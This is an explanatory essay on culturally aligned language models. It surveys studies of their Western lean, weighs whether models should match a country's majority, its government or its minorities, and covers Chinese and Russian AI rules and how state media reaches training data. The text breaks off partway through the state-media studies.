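# Should a culturally aligned language model represent a culture's majority, its state or its minorities?

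## What it means to align a language model with a culture

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers usually make one in two stages. First they train it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and it learns the patterns in that text, including the opinions of the people who wrote it. Then human raters compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. The model can pick up values at either stage without anyone writing them into the program. If most of the writers and raters assume that adults choose their own spouses, the model will tend to answer as if everyone shared that assumption.

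Those writers and raters are an unrepresentative sample of humanity. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites a count of more than 1,800 training datasets in which creators from Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2% of the total. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) points out that the big American developers also tend to hire American crowd workers as raters. Yet people in Lagos, Jakarta and Chicago all ask the same models about work, marriage and religion. Researchers worried that this would spread one dominant outlook and make people's beliefs more alike, so they began to call for cultural alignment. Cultural alignment is the degree to which a model's answers on questions of value match those of a chosen population, and the difficulty is in choosing that population.

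### How researchers found a Western lean

The first large measurement covered only the United States. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American polls, a dataset they named OpinionQA, to nine models. They compared the probability that a model gave each option with the share of Americans who chose it. Each of the 60 demographic groups they examined was closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. Tuning also changed whom the models resembled. Models with only the first stage of training came closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models came closest to liberal, educated and well-off people. The newest of these tuned models typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, though no group of people is that unanimous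 on a contested question. Telling a model which group to answer for helped only modestly, and the gaps between groups remained.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, holds 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey (WVS), an international survey of values that researchers carry out in waves and that has become the usual human benchmark for this work. They tested one model, from the AI company Anthropic. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they could still differ widely from Americans' answers. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy"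 a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose that option.

Around the same time, AI companies and some psychologists were describing models as "human-like" or as performing at "human level". In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) replied that this depends on which humans the models are compared with. They gave WVS questions to OpenAI's GPT and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The more a nation's culture differed from that of the United States, the less GPT resembled its people, with a correlation of -0.70 (where -1 would be a perfect inverse relation). The pattern also appeared outside opinion questions. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" and asked which two belong together, people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies are more likely to pair hair with beard, because they belong to the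 same category. People elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because they are used together. GPT's answers on such tasks were closest to those of the Dutch, Finns, Swedes and Irish.

### Newer models, and what naming a country does

Those models are obsolete, but newer ones lean the same way. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave a standard questionnaire on national culture to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Five gave answers closest to those of the United States, though the comparison covered only six countries. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested twelve models using a well-known map that places countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on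 the map, and all ten, including the Chinese-made ones, fell in the self-expression half. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, offer some contrary evidence. They found that American and Chinese models follow the trends of their own countries, but that comparison included only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed.

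The direction of the lean is better established than its size. Nguyen and Ahmad also varied the wording and tone of their instructions without changing the questions. Switching from a neutral to a friendly or combative tone moved one model 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between real countries. In 42% of model-question pairs, this kind of noise was larger than the differences between models that the test was meant to detect. These results give very little support to claims that a model "is" Danish or Canadian in its values.

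The simplest way to bring a model's answers closer to a country's opinions is to name the country in the prompt. Prompting in the country's language is a poor substitute. Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian and still got answers closer to American opinion than to Russian, and Rystrøm and colleagues found that better command of a language does not reliably bring a model closer to the values of that language's speakers. How well naming the country works depends a good deal on the task.

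Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) got the most encouraging result, in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*. They asked four models (GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8) to estimate what share of a population would choose each option, and placed the estimates for 40 countries on the same kind of map. With no country named, the models missed a country's true position by 0.49 to 0.62 units on average, which is worse than the 0.40 error from putting every country in the middle of the map. Naming the country cut the error to between 0.15 and 0.24. The remaining errors varied by country. Iran's estimated position was almost right, while four of the five worst errors were in East and Southeast Asia. The estimates were also somewhat out of date, on average most like a survey taken 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one.

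Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, found a much smaller effect with slightly older models. When they asked GPT-5.4 how someone from a country would respond, the gap between its answers and that country's fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap fell by 6%. The gains were largest on religion and small or negative on trust in institutions and on democracy.

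Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies calculated their results. Daryani and colleagues asked for percentages and compared average positions, where many errors can cancel out. Wedgwood and colleagues took one answer per question and compared it with the full spread of human answers, which no single answer can match. Still, country prompts do sometimes fail outright. When Luther and Brown prompted their eight models to answer as French people, all eight ended up closer to the United States than to France.

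### Knowing, expressing and respecting

People who ask for a culturally aligned model may want any of three things, and a model can provide one without the others. The first is accurate information about a culture, such as what a guest should bring to a wedding or how most people there would answer a survey. The second is advice that reflects the culture's values. The third is respect for the culture's members, which includes not assuming what a particular person thinks.

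Negru and colleagues object that country prompts mix up what a model can report about a culture with the values it applies when nobody has mentioned one. Wedgwood and colleagues' results show that the two can differ. When the prompt said only that the user was from a given country, GPT-5.4's gap barely moved, from 0.343 to 0.336. The model did much better when asked for a forecast from the same country name, so it could draw on some of the relevant information but did not do so by default. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether it should. A woman who mentions that she is from Egypt has not asked for the average Egyptian's opinion. A related gap exists within prediction. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, describe earlier work in which models could state a group's split of opinion accurately but failed to reproduce it when they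 answered one respondent at a time.

The values a model expresses matter most to users when it gives advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) audits the advice three leading models gave on personal dilemmas from people in ten countries. Compared with responses to the World Values Survey, the advice was too individualist overall, and most of all for Nigeria. For Japan it was not individualist enough, which the audit attributes to the models reflecting old stereotypes about the Japanese rather than their current survey answers.

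That sort of error is also disrespectful. In the clearest early case, Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74% and explained this by citing Orthodox morality and traditional family values. About 31% of Russians chose that option, roughly the same share as among Americans. Although the model's answers had become more similar to Russian opinion across the survey as a whole, on this question it still presented a stereotype as the majority view.

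### Three candidates for "the culture"

So far, "a country's values" has meant an average or a table of percentages for everyone in the country. Durmus and colleagues admit that this hides disagreement within a country and that it is unclear what a model should do about dissenters. The main candidates for whom the model should match are the majority, the state and minorities.

- **The majority.** The model answers as most members of the culture would. When no option has more than half, the usual stand-in is the most common answer, the option chosen by more people than any other.
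- **The state.** The model answers in line with the positions the government has set out in law, policy or official guidance, whether or not most citizens share them.
- **Minorities.** The model represents smaller groups within the culture, such as a religious, ethnic or regional community, whose answers differ from the national pattern.

On many questions, a culture's majority, state and minorities give the same answer, so nobody has to choose between them. The three disagree on questions such as abortion, the role of religion and the treatment of migrants, which are also the questions people most want a culturally aligned model to get right.

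### Two kinds of score

An alignment score measures how closely a model's survey answers match people's. The two basic ways to compute it can rank the same models in opposite orders.

An agreement score measures how often the model's answer to a question matches that of a randomly chosen respondent. If *p* is the share of respondents who choose an option and *q* is the share of the model's answers that go to it, the expected agreement is the sum of *p* × *q* over all the options.

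A distance score compares the model's answers with the population's answer distribution, which is the share of people who choose each option. Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving an answer from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" counts as one step, and moving it to "not at all" counts as more. They divide the distance by its largest possible value, subtract the result from 1 and average over the questions, so that 1 is a perfect match. When the options have no natural order, it is enough to measure the share of the model's answers that would have to change to make the two distributions the same.

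In an invented country, 60% of people choose option A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C. The options have no order, and the government's position is C. Within a minority that makes up 20% of the population, 10% choose A, 80% choose B and 10% choose C. Here is how four models would do.

| What the model does | Agreement with a random citizen | Agreement with a minority member | Distance from the national distribution | Distance from the minority's distribution |
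|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 60% | 10% | 40% | 90% |
| Samples from the national distribution | 46% | 31% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers C | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Always answers B | 30% | 80% | 70% | 20% |

The 46% comes from 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1. The sampling model gives B and C exactly as often as citizens do, which lowers its agreement score, because each time it answers B it gives up a 60% chance of a match for a 30% one. However opinion is split, no strategy gets a higher agreement score than always giving the most common answer. A developer who trains a model to raise that score is therefore pushing it towards flattening, a loss of variety in which people who differ all get the same views. The sampling model does best on the distance score, with a perfect zero. Researchers use the term distributional pluralism for giving each view as often as it occurs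 in a population.

A model can have a perfect national score and still match the minority poorly. The sampling model matches the country exactly, but half of its answers would have to change to match the minority, because a fifth of the population has only a fifth of the weight in the national figures. The model that always answers C scores badly in every column, even though it does what the government wants. Scores based on surveys of citizens don't measure how well a model represents the state, so measuring that requires a different comparison, such as one with a list of official positions.

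Switching the target to the minority also leaves open which score to use. A model that sampled from the minority's distribution of answers would agree with minority members 66% of the time, while the model that always answers B would agree with them 80% of the time. The second model is the better representative by the agreement score, but it would never give the answer of the one in five minority members who chose A or C.

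## The majority: matching a country's typical answers

Most research on cultural alignment takes a country's average or most common answers as its target without arguing for it. A full argument for matching the majority needs four premises:

1. A model should express the values of the people it serves.
2. The country is the right unit for picking out those people.
3. Surveys capture the country's values.
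4. Where people in the country disagree, the most common view should prevail.

Together, these premises imply that a model for Indonesians should give the answers most Indonesians give in surveys. Someone who accepts all but the last would still consult the surveys but would want the model to reflect the whole spread of answers.

### Do people want a model to share their values?

A model that helps a man decide whether to take in his ageing mother has to weigh duty against independence, and no way of doing so is neutral. If its advice will reflect some set of values regardless, the man's own seem a more justified choice than those of American crowd workers.

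Users rarely ask a model to give the typical opinions of their compatriots. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the core principles that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the replies, and no other value reached 25%. About 18% of people objected to a model that is biased or tries to influence its users' opinions, while only 1% wanted one that does. A few wanted answers that match their religion, and 12% wanted some form of customisation, but these were mostly requests to fit a person or a situation. The replies averaged 40 words and came from English-speaking crowd workers, so they show what came to mind first.

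A survey specifically about culture points towards restraint. In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) questioned 5,629 people in 13 countries. They report no question on whether a model should hold the respondent's values. The closest one asks whether there are aspects of the respondent's culture that generative AI should never represent. The share who said yes ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon, which had only 56 respondents. People often named prayers, sacred objects or historical traumas.

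There is better evidence that people want some adaptation. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*, participants in a public forum preferred wearable AI devices that suit their culture and region to a single global design. But a device can adapt its language and manners without adopting local opinions on divorce. The surveys therefore support a model that knows a culture and respects its members much more clearly than one that expresses the culture's opinions. This leaves a narrower version of the premise, that defaulting to foreign values needs a justification when a model can't avoid relying on some values.

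### Is the country the right unit?

Researchers often group people by country out of habit. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), for example, does so because it is the norm in research on language technology. A paper from the National University of Singapore (NUS) objects that nationality, ethnicity and language are vague proxies for culture. Many ordinary people would also group themselves differently. When van Liemt and colleagues let respondents pick the three identities that matter most to their culture, 48% chose religion or tradition and 36% chose nationality. In Nigeria, 70% chose ethnicity or tribe and 27% chose nationality.

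Social scientists disagree about this too. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) summarises the dispute. Fischer and Schwartz argue that values vary much more within countries than between them. Akaliyski and colleagues reply that people organise themselves around nations, which are powerful cultural units with a stronger influence than demographic groups or global religions. Both sides can be partly right. Average height, for example, differs reliably between countries, but people within any one country differ in height by far more than the national averages do.

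Wightman and colleagues then measured how much the country matters for language models. They put value questions from the European Social Survey to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each, and kept each model's most frequent answer to each question. They compared these answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. Each person got an alignment score from 0 to 1, which is higher the closer their answers are to the model's. The prompts named no country, so the scores show whom the models resemble by default.

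The differences between social groups followed a pattern:

- **Religion.** Muslims scored 0.035 below the average, the lowest of any social group. The widest gap between denominations, with Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians at one end and Protestants at the other, was 0.051.
- **Income.** People who felt most comfortable on their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who felt least comfortable.
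- **Ethnic majority.** People who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority scored 0.01 below the average.

The gap between Sweden, the best-matched country, and Bulgaria, the worst, was larger than any of these, at 0.090. Depending on the model, country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in individual scores, about as much as 15 social variables combined. The differences between countries barely shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's sample to give it the same social mix as the whole survey, so countries' social make-up, such as their share of graduates, explains little of them.

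So a developer who ignored countries and looked only at religion, income and education would lose information. But country and social variables together explained only 28% to 43% of the variation. Some of the rest is noise in survey answers, and some is disagreement between people who share a country and social characteristics. The result also depends on what counts as a value. On 21 questions about basic personal values, which ask people how much they resemble someone with a given trait, country explained much less for most of the models. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to the broader questions, on matters such as climate policy and gay rights, may reflect a country's political climate and media.

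People in a country could also lack a shared view on a given topic, even if country predicts opinion well on average. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) uses cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, to test for shared views. The method measures how strongly each pair of respondents' answers correlate, then finds the single pattern that accounts for the most agreement. It calculates a consensus answer to each question, giving more weight to people who fit the pattern. If no single pattern accounts for much of the agreement, the group has no consensus for a model to match.

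They applied this method to World Values Survey answers from ten countries on 12 topics, and separately to the answers ten models gave to country-specific prompts. On religious values, the models' consensus matched the human one on every question in the five more ethnically diverse countries and on 80% of questions in the other five, but the models agreed with each other more than people did. The models also agreed more than people on science and technology, where their consensus matched the human one on fewer than half of the questions. A model can therefore identify a country's typical view but exaggerate how widely people hold it, or present a consensus that doesn't exist. The method itself favors the majority, because dissenters count for less in the consensus answer.

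Even where a national consensus exists, Nigerians as a whole may not speak for a woman who thinks of her culture as Yoruba.

### Do surveys capture a country's values?

*Rethinking AI cultural alignment* (2025) points out that current methods rely mainly on fixed collections of survey results. To compare countries, researchers need a question to measure the same attitude everywhere. Agreement that children should learn obedience might reflect piety in one place and worry about school discipline in another. Wightman and colleagues cite a warning from Alemán and Woods that the WVS's value scales fail this requirement outside advanced post-industrial democracies, which are the countries where the Western lean of language models does the least damage. This problem undermines claims that a model is closer to Denmark than to Nigeria more than it undermines an attempt to match Nigerians' answers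 to one question. Matching a country's answers is also limited by the authorities in some countries, including China, who restrict which questions surveys may include.

The WVS has been public for decades, so models have probably also been trained on it. Wightman and colleagues think current models have very likely memorised its questions and results, though they did not check. A model that has memorised the published percentages can score well without applying the same values when a user describes a family quarrel.

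Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) reject survey statistics as a measure of culture in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*. They see a group's culture as whatever its members regard as their own and what binds them together. They argue that sorting answers by class or education misses this, because Portuguese people love fado, a traditional style of song, whatever their schooling.

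One test has 327 questions about things that anyone who grew up in Portugal should know. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36% right, and 78% once the researchers told it to assume a Portuguese context. But the test covers only facts, and its guidelines for question writers give "Who is right in the debate over the legalization of abortion?" as an example of a question to avoid. A perfect score would show that a model knows Portugal well, but not how it handles the issues on which Portuguese people disagree. Surveys, despite their flaws, remain the best evidence available on those issues.

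### Should the most common view prevail?

Developers can try to bring a model closer to a country's answers through cultural fine-tuning, which is further training on data such as survey responses. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, examined how this affects disagreement. They trained six small open models on the World Values Survey answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries. They then told the models to answer as people with particular traits, such as country, sex, age and class, and compared the results with the answers of 80 other respondents per country.

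After training, every model's alignment score rose, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100, but the models' answers became less varied. They used an average of 2.1 to 2.7 different options per question before training and 1.1 to 1.7 afterwards, while people used 3.61. Zhang and colleagues also report that a diversity score fell from at least 17.5 to below 11, compared with 37.9 for people. That score compares answers given for people from different countries, so the fall shows that the models stopped distinguishing between nations. The number of options is a better measure of how well a model represents disagreement, since a model with one answer per question can't represent any.

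Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning anchors models to the majority, but their figures suggest that it flattens opinion without reliably finding the typical view. The trained models settled on nearly one answer per question, yet they gave the most common human answer only 46% to 58% of the time. That was up from around 40% before training, and people themselves gave it 50% of the time.

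On one question, 54% of people said they trusted people of another nationality "somewhat". Nearly all the trained models always answered "do not trust very much", which 27% of people had chosen. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a retreat to a middle option that lies close to most human answers. But under their scoring rule, which gives partial credit, always answering "trust somewhat" would have scored higher on this question, at about 80% compared with about 74%.

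The experiments tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. Larger models, or training methods that reward a model for good answers, might give different results.

Even if a better method always found the majority's answer, developers would still have to justify giving it. The usual defence is that this counts everyone equally and disappoints the fewest people. On these questions, though, the majority's answer would still differ from half of people's answers. The comparison with voting is also imperfect, because people vote when everyone has to live with one result, such as a tax rate. A chatbot holds millions of separate conversations, and one user loses nothing when another gets a different answer. Developers do have to choose a default for users the model has no information about, but that default could be to set out several views.

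### Fair principles instead of popular answers

The philosopher Iason Gabriel proposes a different basis for the choice in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He notes that people hold different moral beliefs and that no one can prove theirs to everyone else's satisfaction, so developers who build one group's morality into a powerful technology impose it on the rest. Gabriel concludes that developers should look for principles that people could accept as fair despite their disagreements.

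He considers three ways to find them. Developers could look for principles, perhaps human rights, that people with different outlooks already support for their own reasons. They could ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. Or they could combine people's actual views through voting or public discussion.

Behind a veil of ignorance, a person who might turn out to belong to a small religious community has little reason to accept a rule that the model always answers as most of the country would. She has more reason to accept rules such as "describe each side accurately" or "don't assume what I believe". But these rules may be too general to settle hard cases, and people disagree about fairness too. If a company in California decides what is fair, the Western lean may return through its choice of rules.

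A defender of majorities could reply that the public should vote on the principles, but the same problem would arise in that vote. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a test of how language models influence users' views, includes two proposals for chatbots to present the trade-offs on a topic from the perspectives of the user's national organisations. A majority could choose the first, which applies whatever those organisations' record on human rights or marginalised groups, over the second, which makes an exception for perspectives that violate fundamental rights or marginalise some groups.

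### Three ways of asking the public

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, gives outvoted groups the most protection. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a "constitution", the list of rules that Anthropic uses to train its models. Software sorted them into two groups by how they voted, and the organisers favoured statements that were popular in both. They left out proposals that divided the groups, such as putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The smaller group could therefore block a principle but not add one that the larger group disliked.

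That protection covers only groups large enough for the software to detect. A community that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten people in such a sample, and the software would count them as part of one of the two blocs. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also note that the only participatory constitution they could find had no participants from outside the United States.

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme paid outside teams to test methods of public consultation. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to contested requests, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour. Where the public disagreed with the rules, OpenAI changed some and kept others. An outvoted group has no veto under this arrangement, so it depends on OpenAI's judgement or on settings that let individual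 users adjust the model.

Meta's Community Forums, run with Stanford University, add discussion before the vote. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the October 2023 forum, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend on 38 proposals about chatbots. They read arguments for and against, talked in small groups and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. A main issue was whether chatbots should follow global norms or adapt to each user's background.

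Stanford treated the four countries as separate forums and weighted each sample to match its national population. A minority had a chance to persuade others in these forums, and people who used chatbots and people who didn't generally moved closer together. But in the ratings, each group counted only in proportion to its size. The report breaks the results down by gender, age, education and chatbot use but not by religion or ethnicity, so readers can't tell whether a religious minority lost every vote. The ratings also don't bind Meta. Its *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes them as feedback to consider alongside advice from experts and others.

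Language barriers keep some people from taking part. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* discusses a 2024 forum that covered five countries but took place only in English, Hindi, Turkish and Arabic. An Indian who spoke only Tamil could not join the discussion.

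## The state: values set by government

Governments have begun to write values into their AI laws and to pay for models of their own. What they ask of a model can differ a good deal. In 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over Zhenbao Island, in a river on their border. A user who asks whether China's part in the battle was justified could get an answer from any of three kinds of model:

- **A model that obeys local law** leaves out whatever the law prohibits. If the law allows it, the model can set out both countries' accounts and stop there.
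- **A model that reports the government's position** tells the user that Beijing regards the fighting as self-defence. It can add that Moscow disagreed.
- **A model that adopts the government's position** answers that the fighting was self-defence, as if this were settled.

Every company operating legally in a country has to offer the first kind of model, and reporting an official position just provides accurate information. Only the third kind has the state as its target for cultural alignment.

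### The case for the state

People who disagree about religion or migration still need common rules, and governments have recognised authority to make them. Many governments already decide what schools teach and what broadcasters may air. A chatbot that millions of pupils consult could reasonably fall under the same authority. Voters in Kenya can also hold their elected government to account, which they cannot do with a company in California.

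The best argument for letting a government set a model's values is that models lean Western by default, so a small country that does nothing gets values that nobody there chose. Individual users can't bargain with OpenAI, but a government can set conditions for access to its market or pay for an alternative. It can also protect a small religious community from the majority, which a model trained to match national survey averages can't do.

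The obvious objection is that a state's values may differ from its people's. A government's authority to collect a tax doesn't entitle it to say what citizens think of that tax. Governing parties often win less than half the vote, and official positions can reverse after an election while people's values hardly change. Where there are no free elections, the argument that governments are accountable to voters doesn't apply.

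Adopting the government's values can also weaken accountability where it exists. Voters judge a government partly on what they read, and more and more of them read answers from language models. If those answers favor the government on disputed questions, they weaken the check that was supposed to justify the government's control. Foreign defaults are a reason for someone local to choose the values, but that could be a court, a public assembly or the user. The case for the state therefore gives a model good reason to obey the state's laws, but much less reason to repeat its opinions.

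### What the Chinese and Russian rules require

China's main rule is Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. In AGORA's English translation (2023), it requires providers and users of generative AI to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", twelve official values that include patriotism, civility and the rule of law. The same clause prohibits content that incites separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with terrorism, obscenity and false information. Another clause requires measures against discrimination by ethnicity, faith or region.

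The regulation covers services for the public in mainland China and exempts research that never reaches the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules and can use "technical measures" against foreign ones.

Despite the word "interim", these measures are still in force. DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2026) lists them among the rules that apply while China has no single AI law. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, also treats them as part of the current framework. According to the regulator, chatbots including ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen now have stricter review of their training data and output. But the campaign behind these changes targeted false information, vulgar content, impersonation and harm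 to children, so it is poor evidence of how strictly officials enforce the political clauses.

A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets measurable requirements for developers. It counts eight types of content as breaches of socialist core values, such as incitement to subvert state power, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of these types. At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of all the standard's 31 listed risks, which also include discrimination and privacy violations.

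The standard also requires a second bank of at least 500 questions that a model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, beliefs, ethnicity and history, so a model that refused every political question would not meet it. CSET doubts the stricter requirements are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete and release models so quickly.

As written, then, the rules allow a model to comply by avoiding forbidden content, which is closer to obeying the state than to adopting its views. Whether that distinction holds in practice depends on how broadly officials read phrases such as "harming the national image". Under a broad reading, a balanced answer about a protest could break the rules, so a cautious developer would probably train the model to give the official line.

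Russia's law is newer and vaguer about values. The president signed it in July 2026, and it creates two categories of large model, sovereign and national. Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* explains that developers must build a sovereign model entirely in Russia from Russian components, while a national model may contain foreign components. Developers must keep the servers and data for both in Russia. The government may reserve some uses for these models, and Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as an example of a sensitive area.

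Accounts of the law differ on how closely it ties these models to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Meduza describes respect for those values as one of several general principles, alongside human rights and free will. But Interfax reports Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko as saying that AI models must fully correspond to traditional values and that the law sets out criteria for sovereign and national models. Developers who follow Grigorenko may repeat the mistake of the model that wrongly presented most Russians as condemning sex between unmarried adults, because an official account of tradition can be just as far from what Russians tell pollsters.

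### Turning official values into a score

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a model trained on official values and a scheme for marking answers on topics that are sensitive in China. They further trained a Chinese version of Meta's Llama 3 on 33.7 gigabytes of text, including official news, government websites and policies. Then they had one model write hostile questions about China and a second model answer them. They instructed the second model to keep to the Chinese position while "filled with love and respect for your motherland". A third model removed evasive or off-message answers, which left 64,238 training examples.

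The test has 174 questions, in Chinese and English, on sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity. A small Qwen model scores each answer from 0 to 5. An answer gets 5 if it is "fully in line with the mainstream values of China" and takes China's perspective, and 3 if it is neutral. It gets 1 if it completely contradicts mainstream values, fails to represent the position of "the Chinese side" or contains false information. A non-answer gets 0.

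This scheme puts the majority's values, the government's position and factual accuracy on one scale. Because the score uses no survey of the public, it could not show whether most Chinese people disagreed with an official position. Gao and colleagues compared the marks with those of human annotators and found them identical about 87% of the time. This is evidence that the marking model grades much as the annotators do, but it doesn't show whether the standard describes public opinion.

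The scheme also scores a model higher for adopting a position than for reporting one. When asked about Zhenbao Island, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave several perspectives, while the new model defended China's actions as justified. The new model averaged 4.80 in Chinese and 4.59 in English, against 2.86 and 2.10 for GPT-4o. The same adversarial training also worked on a small Qwen model, raising its English score from 3.31 to 4.87, so a state that wants a model to adopt its positions faces no great technical obstacle.

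Other Chinese researchers make a more modest claim. In *C-VARC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) derived 257,609 rules of behaviour from the core socialist values, and they state that these rules don't represent all the values in Chinese society. To test some of the rules, they asked seven models and five Chinese annotators to choose between answers based on them and answers based on rules from English-language collections. On political questions, the models picked the answer based on the Chinese rule 57% of the time on average, with a range from 25% to 86%. The annotators picked it 68% to 96% of the time.

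Five people can't represent a country, and these five differed noticeably on politics. They were also choosing between an official Chinese rule and a foreign one, so a Chinese person who rejected both could only pick a distractor.

### Do Chinese models share Chinese people's values?

If state rules shaped a model's whole outlook, models from China should resemble Chinese people more than American models do. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested this with ten models from each country, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. They compared the models' answers to two questionnaires with those of Chinese and American people. One has 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, answered by 517 Chinese and 515 American people. The other has 19 World Values Survey questions on whether actions such as divorce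 or euthanasia are justifiable, answered by 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people.

Each model answered 20 times under each set of conditions. Haslett and colleagues first removed any general tendency to give high or low ratings, leaving only the pattern of which items a person or model rated above or below their own average. They then compared each person's pattern with each model's using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and -1 for opposite ones.

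All 20 models resembled the American respondents more than the Chinese ones. On the WVS questions, similarity was about 0.30 lower for Chinese respondents, and the gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Asking in the respondents' language and assigning the model their nationality each raised similarity on these questions by about 0.04. On the moral questionnaire, a model's origin made no detectable difference unless the prompt also assigned a nationality.

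A few topics account for much of the gap. The models and the Americans found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment less justifiable. The Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more permissive on homosexuality than the American ones. Haslett and colleagues suspect the causes are English-heavy training data and training methods that put great weight on avoiding harm. Some Chinese developers may also have trained on the output of American models, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek.

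They conclude that Chinese models reinforce American values in spite of Beijing's directive. That goes a little too far, because the WVS has no Chinese answers to some questions about security and political regimes, and the 19 questions they used are about personal and social ethics. The directive is mostly about subversion, separatism and the nation's image, so a model could follow it fully and still express American views on casual sex. The moral questionnaire also separates the two populations badly, because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of other Chinese people. The models, however, leaned towards the Americans much more strongly.

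Still, the results weaken the argument from foreign defaults. China regulates AI more closely than almost any other country, yet its models kept the foreign default on the questions about family and sex where Chinese respondents differ most from Americans.

### How state media gets into foreign models

A state can also influence what models say about politics, even when it neither owns nor regulates them. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how this happens in six linked studies, published in *Nature* as *State media control influences large language models*. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that they could trace to scripts from the Chinese government, and added 198,872 articles from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

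The first study searched for this material in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with it, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove the material just by blocking those sites.

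Companies don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of state media in commercial models. Given the first ten words of a distinctive 20-word phrase from state media, the models completed it 3% to almost 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

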